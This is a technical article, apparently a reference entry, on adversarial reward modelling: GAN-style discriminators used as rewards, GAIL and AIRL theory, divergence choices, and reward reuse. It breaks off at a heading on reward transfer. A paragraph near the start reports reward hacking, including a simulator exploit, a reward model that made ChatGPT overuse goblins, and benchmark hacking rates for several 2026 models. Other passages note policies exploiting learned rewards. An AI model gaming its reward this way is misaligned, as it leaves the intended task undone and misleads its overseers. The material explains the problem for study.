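# Adversarial reward modelling: learning a reward from a discriminator trained against the policy

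## How a discriminator can supply a reward

Adversarial reward modelling trains AI systems on tasks that people can demonstrate but cannot easily score. It trains two models together, a policy and a discriminator. The policy produces the behaviour by giving the probability of each action or answer in each situation. The discriminator is a classifier that learns to distinguish demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the wanted behaviour, from what the policy currently produces. The policy gets more reward for behaviour that the discriminator rates as more likely to be a demonstration. The method took its modern form in 2016 in work on simulated robots, and researchers have since applied it to animated characters and language models.

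Recordings of people walking are easy to find, but nobody has a satisfactory formula for what makes a walk look natural. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a paper on simulated characters, lists some formulas that animators had tried, such as rewarding symmetry or penalising effort. These help with some movements but not others, and someone often has to rebalance them for each new task. Good poems are also plentiful, but what makes them good is even harder to specify, and two good poems on the same subject may not share a line. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses poetry writing as a test for language models because no objective check for a good poem exists.

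The difficulty matters because reinforcement learning, the standard way to train a policy by trial and error, needs a reward, which is a number that scores what the policy does in a given situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. For a language model, the prompt can serve as the situation and the whole answer as the action. Researchers often write the reward by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a common simulated walker, whose reward combines a bonus for staying up, a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for control effort. That reward has no term for a natural gait, so an ugly shuffle can score highly.

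Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a virtual body that exploited a simulator bug to slide along horizontally and never learned to walk. Learning the reward from data does not prevent reward hacking. According to the same review, OpenAI gave its chatbot a "nerdy" personality using a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour in place of a hand-written reward. The model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins, and several versions of ChatGPT came to mention them excessively. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives reward hacking rates as of December 2026 on a 25-scenario benchmark from the security company Gray Swan (2026). The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2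 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Training without a hand-written reward

The simplest alternative to learning a reward is to copy the demonstrator directly. Supervised fine-tuning, called behaviour cloning in control and robotics, trains the model to give high probability to whatever the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. This takes little compute and often works. Its best-known weakness is that errors compound. A simulated walker that leans a little too far ends up in a pose the demonstrations don't cover, so its next mistake is likely to be bigger. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, say that copying tends to succeed only with large amounts of data for this reason. Language models have a similar problem, because they are trained to continue the demonstrator's text but have to continue their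 own when used.

A more basic problem with copying is that the demonstrations may show a good result without including what the model has to produce to get there. Motion recordings contain poses, but a simulated character has to output commands to its joints. Similarly, a published poem doesn't include the thinking that led to it, but a reasoning model has to generate some thinking before it answers.

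Another option is for people or another model to judge which of two outputs is better. The trainer fits a preference model to those judgements and uses it as the reward. This works as well for poems as for other outputs, but Cai and colleagues describe the judgements as often slow and expensive to collect, and a policy can learn to exploit the preference model's errors.

Training a discriminator requires no judgements, because the trainer already knows which examples came from the demonstrations and which from the policy. Unlike copying, the method also scores the policy on its own behaviour, including in situations that its mistakes lead to. It can also work when the demonstrations omit the steps that produced the results. Peng and colleagues gave their discriminator pairs of successive poses without the joint commands, and Cai and colleagues gave theirs finished answers without the reasoning.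 In each case, the policy had to learn through reinforcement learning to produce commands or reasoning that led to results like the demonstrated ones.

Yu and colleagues place this approach within inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour assumed to be good under it. They note that this inference is difficult because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The approach uses a discriminator to select one of these rewards, with a method that comes from image generation.

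### Generative adversarial networks

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) wanted a network that could produce new samples resembling a dataset, such as handwritten digits or small photographs. They trained two networks together. The generator turns random noise into a sample. The discriminator takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the dataset rather than the generator. They compared the networks to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve until the fakes are indistinguishable from real money.

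Both networks are trained on the same quantity, the average of log D(x) over real samples plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated ones, where D(x) is the discriminator's output on a sample x. Training the discriminator raises this sum, which is higher when its answers are confident and correct, and training the generator lowers it. If both networks could represent any function, the game would have a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs one half for every sample. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this as a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing on its own.

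Training the discriminator to perfection before every generator update would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset it would overfit. Goodfellow and colleagues instead alternated a fixed number of discriminator steps (one, in their experiments) with one generator step. Early in training, the generator's fakes are so obvious that the discriminator rejects them all with near certainty. This makes log(1 − D) almost flat, which gives the generator little indication of how to improve. They therefore trained the generator to maximize log D instead, which has the same end point but a much stronger gradient early on.

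"Adversarial" here refers to this contest between two models during training. In AI safety, the word also commonly refers to attacks on a model that already exists. For example, someone might search for a nonsensical answer that a finished reward model scores highly, and then perhaps use it to patch the model. The "adversarial testing" that Gray Swan sells for AI systems is a stress test of this kind. In adversarial reward modelling, the reward model isn't finished until training ends, and the policy's ordinary output becomes the discriminator's next batch of counterexamples.

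### The training loop

Ho and Ermon carried the idea over from images to behaviour. The policy takes the generator's place, with one practical difference. An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change the verdict. A policy that acts in a simulator generally has no such path, because its actions pass through physics that the training algorithm cannot differentiate. Ho and Ermon therefore turned the discriminator's output into a reward and left the rest to reinforcement learning. One round goes like this:

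1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminator for a step or a few steps on a mixture of demonstrations and policy samples, so that its output goes up on the demonstrations and down on the samples.
3. Score the policy's samples with the discriminator and convert each output into a reward.
4. Update the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable.
5. Go back to the beginning with the new policy.

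Implementations differ in when they score the samples and in how they do the conversion in step 3. Peng and colleagues score samples as they collect them, before the discriminator's update, so the rewards come from the previous round's discriminator. A standard conversion is −log(1 − D), which grows as D approaches 1. Ho and Ermon's reward is equivalent, but they reverse the labels, so D is high for the policy's behaviour, and they treat log D as a cost to reduce. In the simplest version that Cai and colleagues describe, the discriminator is a language model, which they call a critic. It reasons about an answer and then attributes it to the expert or the policy. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic chooses the expert and 0 otherwise.

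Some techniques serve only to keep the joint training of the policy and discriminator stable. Ho and Ermon limit how far the policy can move in a single round, since a noisy estimate could otherwise make it much worse. Peng and colleagues store samples from earlier rounds and train the discriminator on those as well, so that it does not overfit to the latest batch. Cai and colleagues do the same to help their critic retain what it learned earlier. A minor drawback is that the discriminator then compares the demonstrations with a mix of past and present policies, so its output is only approximately right for the current one.

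### A worked example

Suppose the demonstrations come from a poet who writes rhymed poems 80% of the time and unrhymed poems 20% of the time, and the policy starts out doing the reverse. Mix 100 of the poet's poems with 100 of the policy's. Of the 100 rhymed poems in the mix, 80 are the poet's, so an ideal discriminator gives a rhymed poem a 0.8 probability of being a demonstration. Of the 100 unrhymed poems, 20 are the poet's, so it gives an unrhymed poem 0.2. Goodfellow and colleagues proved the general rule that an ideal discriminator's output for x is the probability of x under the demonstrations, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of x under the policy.

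These outputs reward rhyme, so the policy shifts towards it. As it shifts, the same rule gives new numbers:

| Policy's share of A | Output for A | Output for B | Updated reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | A, strongly |
| 60% | 0.57 | 0.33 | A, less strongly |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |
| 100% | 0.44 | 1.00 | B |

The reward for a rhymed poem falls from 0.80 to 0.50 during training, even though rhymed poems have not got worse, because the discriminator's output compares the demonstrations with the current policy. It stops favouring rhymed poems exactly when the policy's mix of poems matches the poet's.

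If the discriminator is frozen after the first round, the rewards stay at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A policy that chooses A with probability p then earns 0.2 + 0.6p on average. This is highest at p = 1, so the policy ends up rhyming every time unless something else restrains it, such as a penalty for straying from its starting point. The poet's own mix would earn only 0.68, against 0.8 for a policy that always rhymes. The frozen reward indicates the right direction to move but not where to stop. Goodfellow and colleagues warn of a similar failure in image generation: if the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator, it can collapse many different noise inputs into the same image.

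Whether always rhyming is a failure depends on why the poet sometimes didn't rhyme. If the poet left some poems unrhymed for variety, the policy has lost that variety. If the unrhymed poems were lapses, the policy has improved on the poet, and an updated discriminator would undo the improvement by rewarding the policy for reproducing the lapses. The method trains the policy to match the demonstrations, so its target is only as good as they are.

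Updating the discriminator does not guarantee that training settles down. Suppose the policy moves each round to whatever is best under the latest discriminator. It goes from 20% A to 100% A. The new outputs are 0.44 for A and 1.00 for B, so it jumps to 100% B. The outputs then become 1.00 for A and 0.17 for B, so it jumps back to 100% A, and the cycle repeats forever. Small policy steps avoid this, and the convergence proof of Goodfellow and colleagues assumes them, along with a discriminator that reaches its ideal output every round. The policy also needs to keep some randomness, because if it stops writing unrhymed poems altogether, it never receives the reward of 1.00 for them. Ho and Ermon's formula can include a bonus for randomness, though they used it on only one of their nine control tasks.

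There is more reason to update the discriminator when the policy finds a real exploit. Suppose there is a third option, C, a nonsensical list of rhyming words, which the poet never wrote. A discriminator that relies on rhyme alone might give C an output of 0.9, more than any real poem gets, and if it stays frozen, the policy will produce nothing but C. If the discriminator keeps learning, these lists appear in later rounds among the policy's samples but never among the demonstrations, so the ideal output for them is zero, and training on them removes the exploit.

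That correction works only if the discriminator can distinguish C from a poem, which depends on its inputs as well as its capacity. Peng and colleagues gave their discriminator the character's joint rotations, its velocities and the positions of its hands and feet at two successive moments, and deliberately left out any information about the task. The discriminator therefore wouldn't penalize a character that walked well but to the wrong place, so they added a separate hand-written reward for reaching the right one.

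## Theory: what the game between policy and discriminator optimises

Training a policy against a changing reward is an older idea than generative adversarial networks. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a way to imitate an expert whose reward is unknown. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might include speed and distance from other cars. If the learner's average features equal the expert's, the learner gets the same average reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. In 2007 Umar Syed and Robert Schapire turned this into an explicit game, in which an adversary picks the reward that makes the learner do worst relative to the expert.

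Ho and Ermon write the methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire as one problem, which is to find the policy that minimises the largest gap between the expert's expected reward and its own, over all rewards in an allowed set. In both methods, the reward is a weighted sum of features. Abbeel and Ng allow any weights whose squares add up to at most one, so the largest gap equals the Euclidean distance between the expert's average features and the policy's. Syed and Schapire allow only non-negative weights that add up to one, so the adversary, which chooses the reward, puts all the weight on the feature where the policy does worst relative to the expert.

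The weak point is the list of features. A policy can do as well as the expert on every reward the features can express and still behave differently, if the expert's real reward isn't one of them. For a natural walk, choosing the features is most of the difficulty of specifying a reward in the first place.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues worked on another difficulty in 2008, which is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. Their method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the demonstrator produces a trajectory τ, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, with probability

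p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z

where r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. Z is the sum of exp(r) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The demonstrator can make mistakes under this model, but costly mistakes are exponentially rarer. Training picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. For the poet who rhymes 80% of the time, a rhymed poem has to be worth log 4, or about 1.39, more than an unrhymed one. A policy reproduces the demonstrator's distribution if it maximises its reward plus its entropy, a measure of how random its choices are.

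Z is hard to compute except in small problems with known dynamics. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes a later method, guided cost learning, which estimates Z from a policy's samples and trains that policy on the current reward. This method therefore alternates between fitting a reward and improving a policy, without a discriminator.

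### From inverse reinforcement learning to a discriminator

Ho and Ermon got to the discriminator by asking what policy comes out if one runs inverse reinforcement learning and then trains a policy on the resulting reward. Their answer uses the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state s and takes each action a there, with later steps discounted:

q(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

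Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and γ is a number below one that reduces the weight of later steps. The policy's expected total reward is Σ q·r, the sum over all state-action pairs of how often each pair occurs times its reward. Two policies with similar occupancy measures therefore earn similar long-term rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out. Each occupancy measure also belongs to exactly one policy, so a policy that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure, written p(s, a), matches the demonstrator.

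Inverse reinforcement learning, in Ho and Ermon's version, looks for the reward r that maximises

Σ p·r − max over policies of (Σ q·r + H) − ψ(r)

where H is the policy's entropy and ψ is a penalty that rules out or discourages some rewards. The best r gives the demonstrator a high score and leaves other policies little room to score higher. Ho and Ermon proved that a policy trained on this reward, with the entropy bonus, is the one that minimises

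max over r of (Σ p·r − Σ q·r − ψ(r)) − H

The proof relies on the objective being convex in q and concave in r, which allows the maximum and minimum to be swapped. The reward and the policy then form a saddle point, and an algorithm can search for the policy directly instead of solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward.

The choice of ψ determines what kind of matching this is. If ψ is constant, the adversary can punish any mismatch without limit, so the only solution is q = p everywhere. If ψ is zero for rewards in an allowed set and infinite outside it, the result is the game of Abbeel and Ng or of Syed and Schapire, with an entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon wanted something as flexible as a constant penalty that would still be practical in large environments. They allowed any positive reward, with the penalty

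ψ(r) = Σ p·(r − log(1 − e⁻ʳ))

This looks arbitrary, but they chose it for what happens when it goes into the game. Write D = 1 − e⁻ʳ, which lies between 0 and 1, so that r = −log(1 − D). The two Σ p·r terms cancel, and what remains is

max over D of (Σ p·log D + Σ q·log(1 − D))

which is the discriminator's training objective, with D as the probability of "demonstration". The reward −log(1 − D) comes out of the same substitution. Ho and Ermon called the resulting method generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. With D in this sense, the formula is the one given in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018).

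The penalty is smallest when r = log 2 on the demonstrations, which corresponds to D = ½, and it rises without limit as their reward approaches zero. Because the penalty is averaged over the demonstrations, it adapts to the dataset, whereas the older methods fix the allowed rewards in advance.

### The ideal discriminator measures a density ratio

The best value of D can be worked out separately for each state and action. The quantity to maximise is p·log D + q·log(1 − D). Its slope is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at the value already used in the poetry example:

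D = p / (p + q)

Dividing D by 1 − D gives p/q, so

log D − log(1 − D) = log(p/q)

The left-hand side is the discriminator's log-odds, the number a neural network classifier computes just before converting it into a probability. The right-hand side is the log of the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the behaviour is under the demonstrations than under the policy. When the policy rhymes 20% of the time and the poet 80%, the ratio for a rhymed poem is 4 and the log-odds are 1.39. Once the policy rhymes 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the log-odds to 0.29. Even an excellent poem gets negative log-odds if the policy writes it more often than the poet does.

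Putting the ideal D back into the objective shows what the policy is minimising. The standard way to compare two distributions is the KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p·log(p/q), which is zero only if they are identical. Let m be an equal mix of p and q. The discriminator's best score then equals

KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) − log 4

The sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in the form that Ho and Ermon use. It is zero only when the policy's occupancy measure equals the demonstrator's. This is an advantage over using a fixed list of features, because the expert's reward no longer has to belong to a particular set of rewards. However, the result requires a discriminator that can represent any function of state and action.

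### Separating the reward from the policy

The ideal output p/(p + q) changes whenever the policy does, so an ordinary discriminator never settles on a description of the task that is independent of the policy. Finn and colleagues found a way to separate the two. They noticed that a trainer who can calculate the policy's probability q(τ) for a trajectory doesn't need the discriminator to learn it. They built it in:

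D(τ) = (exp(r(τ))/Z) / (exp(r(τ))/Z + q(τ))

Only r and Z are learned. The log-odds are now r − log Z − log q. For these to equal log p − log q, as they must for an ideal discriminator, r has to equal log p + log Z, and the policy has dropped out. They proved that training with this discriminator is equivalent to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and specifically to guided cost learning, in three steps:

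1. The Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the same estimate of the sum over trajectories that guided cost learning makes from samples.
2. At that Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the reward's parameters equals the gradient of guided cost learning's objective, which is a sample-based version of the maximum-entropy likelihood.
3. If the policy's reward is the log-odds, its expected value is the average of r plus the policy's entropy, minus log Z. The policy cannot change log Z, so it is maximising reward plus entropy, as the maximum-entropy method requires.

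The poet example shows why the separation matters. The ideal r for rhyme is log 4 however often the policy rhymes, and only the log q term changes during training. If the trainer freezes this r and trains a new policy on r plus an entropy bonus, the policy settles at 80% rhymed poems, which is the right mix. If the trainer instead freezes D from the first round and uses it as the reward without an entropy bonus, the policy ends up always rhyming. Freezing isn't the cause of that failure, since a frozen reward can specify the right mix if training has already converged and the policy keeps the entropy bonus.

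To use the structured discriminator, the trainer needs q(τ), the probability that the policy produces trajectory τ. For a language model, this is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In control, the environment's transition probabilities are unknown, but they appear in both p and q and cancel. Summing log-odds over whole trajectories makes training noisy, and Yu and colleagues describe a later method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, that applies the structured discriminator to single steps. GAIL doesn't use the policy's probabilities. Its reward stays mixed up with them inside the discriminator, which the trainer discards at the end.

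### Three rewards and their divergences

A trainer with a discriminator still has to decide how to turn D into a reward. The main candidates are log D, −log(1 − D), and their sum, the log-odds. All three rise with D, but they have different signs and limits:

| Reward | Range | Value at a perfect match | Divergence that a small policy step reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| log D | negative, no lower limit | −0.69 | KL(m‖p) |
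| −log(1 − D) | positive, no upper limit | 0.69 | Jensen–Shannon |
| log D − log(1 − D) | any number | 0 | KL(q‖p), the "reverse" KL |

The last column assumes an ideal discriminator, held fixed while the policy takes its step. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) derived the log-odds entry in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. They also write GAIL's reward as log D and pair it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is not quite right. Ho and Ermon's reward is −log(1 − D), whose gradient reduces that divergence. The gradient of log D instead reduces KL(m‖p), the divergence from the equal mix to the demonstrations. Both divergences reach zero at the same policy, so the error does not affect the claim that a perfect policy matches the demonstrator.

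The choice of reward matters more during training than at the optimum. Ghasemipour and colleagues plot the rewards against the log density ratio. The log-odds reward is positive for behaviour that the policy produces too rarely and negative for behaviour that it produces too often. The log D reward is always negative, while −log(1 − D) is always positive and hardly distinguishes bad behaviour from terrible behaviour. Between D = 0.01 and D = 0.001, −log(1 − D) changes by 0.009, while log D changes by 2.3. In tasks where an episode can end early, the sign of the reward alone also affects whether the policy learns to prolong the episode.

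In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train language models with a function of D multiplied by a verifiable reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. With log D, a correct answer would get a negative reward and an incorrect one would get zero, so the policy would learn to answer incorrectly. −log(1 − D) is never negative, but a single answer could get an enormous reward and make the training updates very noisy. They chose D itself, which lies between 0 and 1. For an ideal discriminator, the expected value of D falls as the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, Σ (p − q)²/(p + q), rises, so this reward also favours matching the demonstrations.

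### When the policy cannot match the demonstrations

If the policy could copy the demonstrator perfectly, the choice between divergences would affect only how training reaches that result. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) looks at cases where it can't. In its example, an expert avoids a tree by going left half the time and right half the time, but the policy can only produce a single spread of directions around an average. The policy can either stick to one side or cover both sides, which also covers the directions that lead into the tree.

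To put numbers on this, compare a policy that always goes left with one that goes left, right and into the tree a third of the time each:

| Policy | KL(p‖q) | Jensen–Shannon | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | infinite | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Left, right or tree, a third each | 0.41 | 0.26 | infinite |

Forward KL, KL(p‖q), is infinite if the policy never does something that the expert does, so it is lower for the policy that crashes. Reverse KL is infinite if the policy does something that the expert never does, so it is lower for the safe policy. Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite. It is also lower for the crashing policy here, but in other cases it is lower for the safe one. Ke and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked every available policy in two small problems. Minimising forward KL or Jensen–Shannon gave policies that blended the expert's options, while minimising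 reverse KL gave policies that kept to one option.

Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL between the demonstrator's actions and the policy's, in the demonstrator's states. Adversarial methods also match the states that the policy reaches to the demonstrator's, and they usually use another divergence. To find out which difference matters, Ghasemipour and colleagues built an adversarial method designed to minimise forward KL. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, with four demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning scored −62, their forward-KL method 7,924 and a reverse-KL method 8,043. The pattern was similar on three other tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from matching states. However, they used only three random seeds per method, and each expert was a trained policy that probably had only one way of running. An expert with two equally good routes is a harder test of the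 divergence, and Ke and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of divergence matters a lot in that case.

Which error is worse depends on the task. A policy that always goes left around a tree is fine, but one that writes only rhymed poems has lost the unrhymed ones, and training with reverse KL does little to restore them.

### Matching averages against the worst-case reward

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) returns to the game of 2004 and 2007 and drops density ratios. The discriminator is any function f of state and action from an allowed class, and its score is the difference between the average of f under the expert and its average under the policy. These averages, called moments, can be estimated from samples, which is not true of the KL divergence in general.

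The policy's shortfall relative to the expert is a difference in average true reward. If the true reward belongs to the allowed class of functions, this shortfall can't exceed the largest difference given by any function in the class. So if training ends with a policy for which no function in the class gives a gap of more than ε per step, the policy's total reward over a task of T steps is within a constant times εT of the expert's.

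Methods that compare actions only in the demonstrator's states have a weaker guarantee. Their possible loss grows with εT², so doubling the length of the task quadruples it, while the possible loss in the adversarial game only doubles. Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cliff. If the policy steps off at the start, which it does with a small probability, it spends the rest of the episode at the bottom. A discriminator trained on the policy's own states can penalise every one of those steps, so even a small chance of falling produces a large gap. Comparing actions in the demonstrator's states reveals only one slightly wrong action. The adversarial policy can still lose εT on this problem, so no better guarantee is possible in general.

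If a policy hacks the reward by finding an exploit that scores highly but does badly on the true reward, the adversary can switch to the true reward, which exposes the exploit. The exploit therefore cannot remain at the end of the game. This holds only if the discriminator's function class includes the true reward or something close to it. The discriminator of Peng and colleagues doesn't meet this condition because it had no information about the task, so the guarantee would cover only the style of the walk.

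The guarantee from Swamy and colleagues also assumes an algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for the game. Their bounds apply to whatever policy it finds, but don't show that alternating updates of two neural networks will find one.

### The same derivation for language models

When a language model gives one answer per prompt, its actions don't affect which prompts it sees. Matching occupancy measures then means giving each answer y to each prompt x the same probability as the expert does. Supervised fine-tuning aims at this directly, but it is hard to apply to models that reason before answering. The probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many chains to add up. Cai and colleagues avoid this sum by learning a reward that depends only on the prompt and the answer.

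They start with a policy that maximises its expected reward minus a KL penalty, which is β times its KL divergence from a fixed reference model. The best such policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This has the same form as the maximum-entropy model, except that answers start from their probability under the reference model and not from equal weights. The next step is to choose r so that π* gives the expert's answers the highest possible likelihood. The log of π* is log π_ref + r/β − log Z, and the reference model doesn't depend on the reward's parameters. The gradient of log Z turns out to be the average gradient of r/β over the answers that π* itself produces. The gradient of the likelihood is therefore

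(1/β) × (average ∇r on expert answers − average ∇r on policy answers)

Following this gradient raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the policy's answers until the average of ∇r is the same for both. If r is a weighted sum of features, ∇r is the list of features, so the updates stop when the policy's average features match the expert's, which is the condition Abbeel and Ng started from.

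Cai and colleagues then set r to the probability that their critic labels an answer "expert". This makes the critic's gradient the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning where the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Both the critic and the policy can therefore train with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt.

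A critic trained this way maximises accuracy, whereas the discriminator in the density-ratio result minimises log loss. The most accurate strategy is to answer "expert" whenever p is greater than q, however small the difference. In the poet example, an ideal critic gives 1 to rhymed poems and 0 to unrhymed ones while the policy rhymes less than 80% of the time, and swaps the scores once it rhymes more. The game's solution is still p = q, because the critic's advantage over guessing is proportional to the total difference between the two distributions and so is zero when they match. But the reward no longer shrinks as the policy approaches that solution, so the policy can overshoot more easily. Cai and colleagues found that training became unstable with this critic, and replaced it with one that compares an expert answer with a policy answer and can declare a tie.

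### Ideal discriminators, unlimited data and fully trained policies

The formula D = p/(p + q) and every divergence in the table of rewards assume an ideal discriminator. Ke and colleagues point out that a real one gives only a lower bound on the divergence, so the policy can bring the estimate to zero while a real difference remains. Reverse KL is especially hard to estimate because the function their discriminator must learn is unbounded, and they warn that learning it may take exponentially many samples. They also proved that the divergence between occupancy measures is never larger than the divergence between whole trajectories, so two sets of trajectories can look identical step by step but differ in how the steps fit together.

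Exact matching also assumes unlimited data. In a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations misses nearly every state and action, and Ho and Ermon note that a policy that matched it exactly would have to avoid everything the demonstrator happened not to do while being recorded. An ideal discriminator could memorise such a dataset, giving 1 to the recorded examples and 0 to everything else. Attempts outside the dataset would then all earn the same reward, however close they were to the demonstrations. In practice the method relies on the discriminator being imperfect, so that it generalises from the demonstrations to similar behaviour.

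The likelihood gradient needs answers from π*, the optimal policy for the current reward. Cai and colleagues instead use answers from the current policy, which has usually had only one update since the reward last changed. Ho and Ermon also take one policy step per round, although their theorem applies to a policy fully trained on the final reward. These shortcuts reduce computation enough to make the methods practical, but neither proof guarantees convergence when they are used. When Ke and colleagues ran their Jensen–Shannon and reverse-KL methods on simulated control tasks, training was slow and repeatedly got stuck at the wrong saddle points. They fixed this by making the task's true reward 20% of the training signal, which isn't possible when the true reward is unknown.

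## Theory: whether the reward can be reused and how many demonstrations are needed

GAIL keeps the policy after training and discards the discriminator, but it would often be useful to keep a reward too. A policy that runs on four legs fails if two of them stop working, but a trainer could still use a reward for moving forward to train a new policy. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) give this kind of reuse as a main reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour. However, many rewards fit the same demonstrations equally well, including some that stop working when the environment changes.

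### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a large family of such rewards. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to the next state s′. The potential that a step adds on arriving in a state is subtracted again on leaving it, so over a long episode everything cancels except the starting state's potential. The policy has no influence over that, so the best policy stays the same. This is called potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added term is safe in every environment.

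Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. An agent starts in room S, where button a takes it to room A and button b takes it to room B. From either room it can only go back to S. Leaving A pays 1 and leaving B costs 1. Take γ = 1 and set the potentials to 0 for S, 1 for A and −1 for B:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
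|---|---|---|
| S to A, with button a | 0 | 1 |
| A to S | 1 | 0 |
| S to B, with button b | 0 | −1 |
| B to S | −1 | 0 |

Under both rewards, a round trip through A earns 1 and a round trip through B loses 1. An expert always presses *a* under either reward, so we cannot distinguish the two rewards from demonstrations, however many we have.

If the buttons are swapped so that a leads to B, an agent trained on the original reward still goes to A, now by pressing b. But if the shaped reward is a function of state and action, it still gives 1 for pressing a in S, even though that 1 reflected the value of the room a used to lead to. A policy trained on the shaped reward therefore always goes to B and loses 1 in real reward on every trip.

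### A discriminator at equilibrium has nothing left to teach

An ordinary discriminator is even less reusable. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, an ideal discriminator outputs ½ for everything either of them does. In the poetry example, a new policy trained on the final scores would get 0.50 for either kind of poem, so the reward would not favour the poet's mix. For behaviour that neither the poet nor the trained policy ever produces, p/(p + q) is 0/0, so the reward there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

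Real discriminators don't quite reach this point, so some signal usually remains. Fu and colleagues warn that this signal tends to be local. The reward is suited to correcting the latest policy's errors and can "forget" the corrections it gave earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new policy on it from scratch. They partly offset this by training the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 rounds.

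The structured discriminator of Finn and colleagues avoids the problem in principle, because the policy's probability is built into it. For single steps it is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

and only f is learned. The output is still ½ at equilibrium, but this now requires f to equal the log of the expert's probability. For the poet, f is log 0.8 for a rhymed poem and log 0.2 for an unrhymed one, which keeps the reward difference of log 4.

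### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues' adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) starts from this single-step discriminator, but scoring single steps creates a new difficulty in longer tasks. The log-probability of an action under a maximum-entropy expert equals its advantage, which is how much better the expert can expect to do in the long run after taking that action than it can expect to do from the state overall. The advantage of pressing button a depends on where that leads, so a policy retrained on f in a changed environment would be rewarded for repeating the expert's old actions.

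AIRL splits f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, so h can absorb whatever depends on the environment's dynamics. The function g depends only on the current state and is the reward that the trainer keeps. During training, the policy's reward is the log-odds, which here equal f − log π(a | s).

Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the expert's long-term value V plus a constant, under these assumptions:

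- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Each action in a given state has one certain outcome.
- The expert is optimal under the maximum-entropy model, and training finds the exact optimal f.
- The environment meets a "decomposability" condition. Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, links carry over from one pair to the next, and every state must be linked to every other.

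The proof starts from the advantage of a step, which is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) when transitions are deterministic. The learned f must equal this on every possible step, so g(s) − h(s) + γh(s′) = r(s) − V(s) + γV(s′). If the states are all linked, the parts that depend on s′ must agree up to a constant, which gives h = V + constant. The remaining parts then give g = r + constant.

In the rooms example, S leads to both A and B, so A and B are linked, but no room leads to both S and A. Because that link is missing, even a reward that depends only on the state can fail in a new building. Suppose the learned reward is 2 in S, −1 in A and −3 in B. A round trip through A still totals 1 and one through B still totals −1, so this reward explains the demonstrations as well as the original does. But in a new building where the agent can stay put, it would remain in S for a reward of 2 per step, when the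 true reward for doing so is zero. The condition would have held if the training environment had allowed the agent to stay put.

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is right for rewards that take only the state and action as input, but too strong for rewards that also take the next state, because the result of Ng and colleagues allows shaping terms that depend on the next state the agent actually reaches.

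### How well the reward transferred

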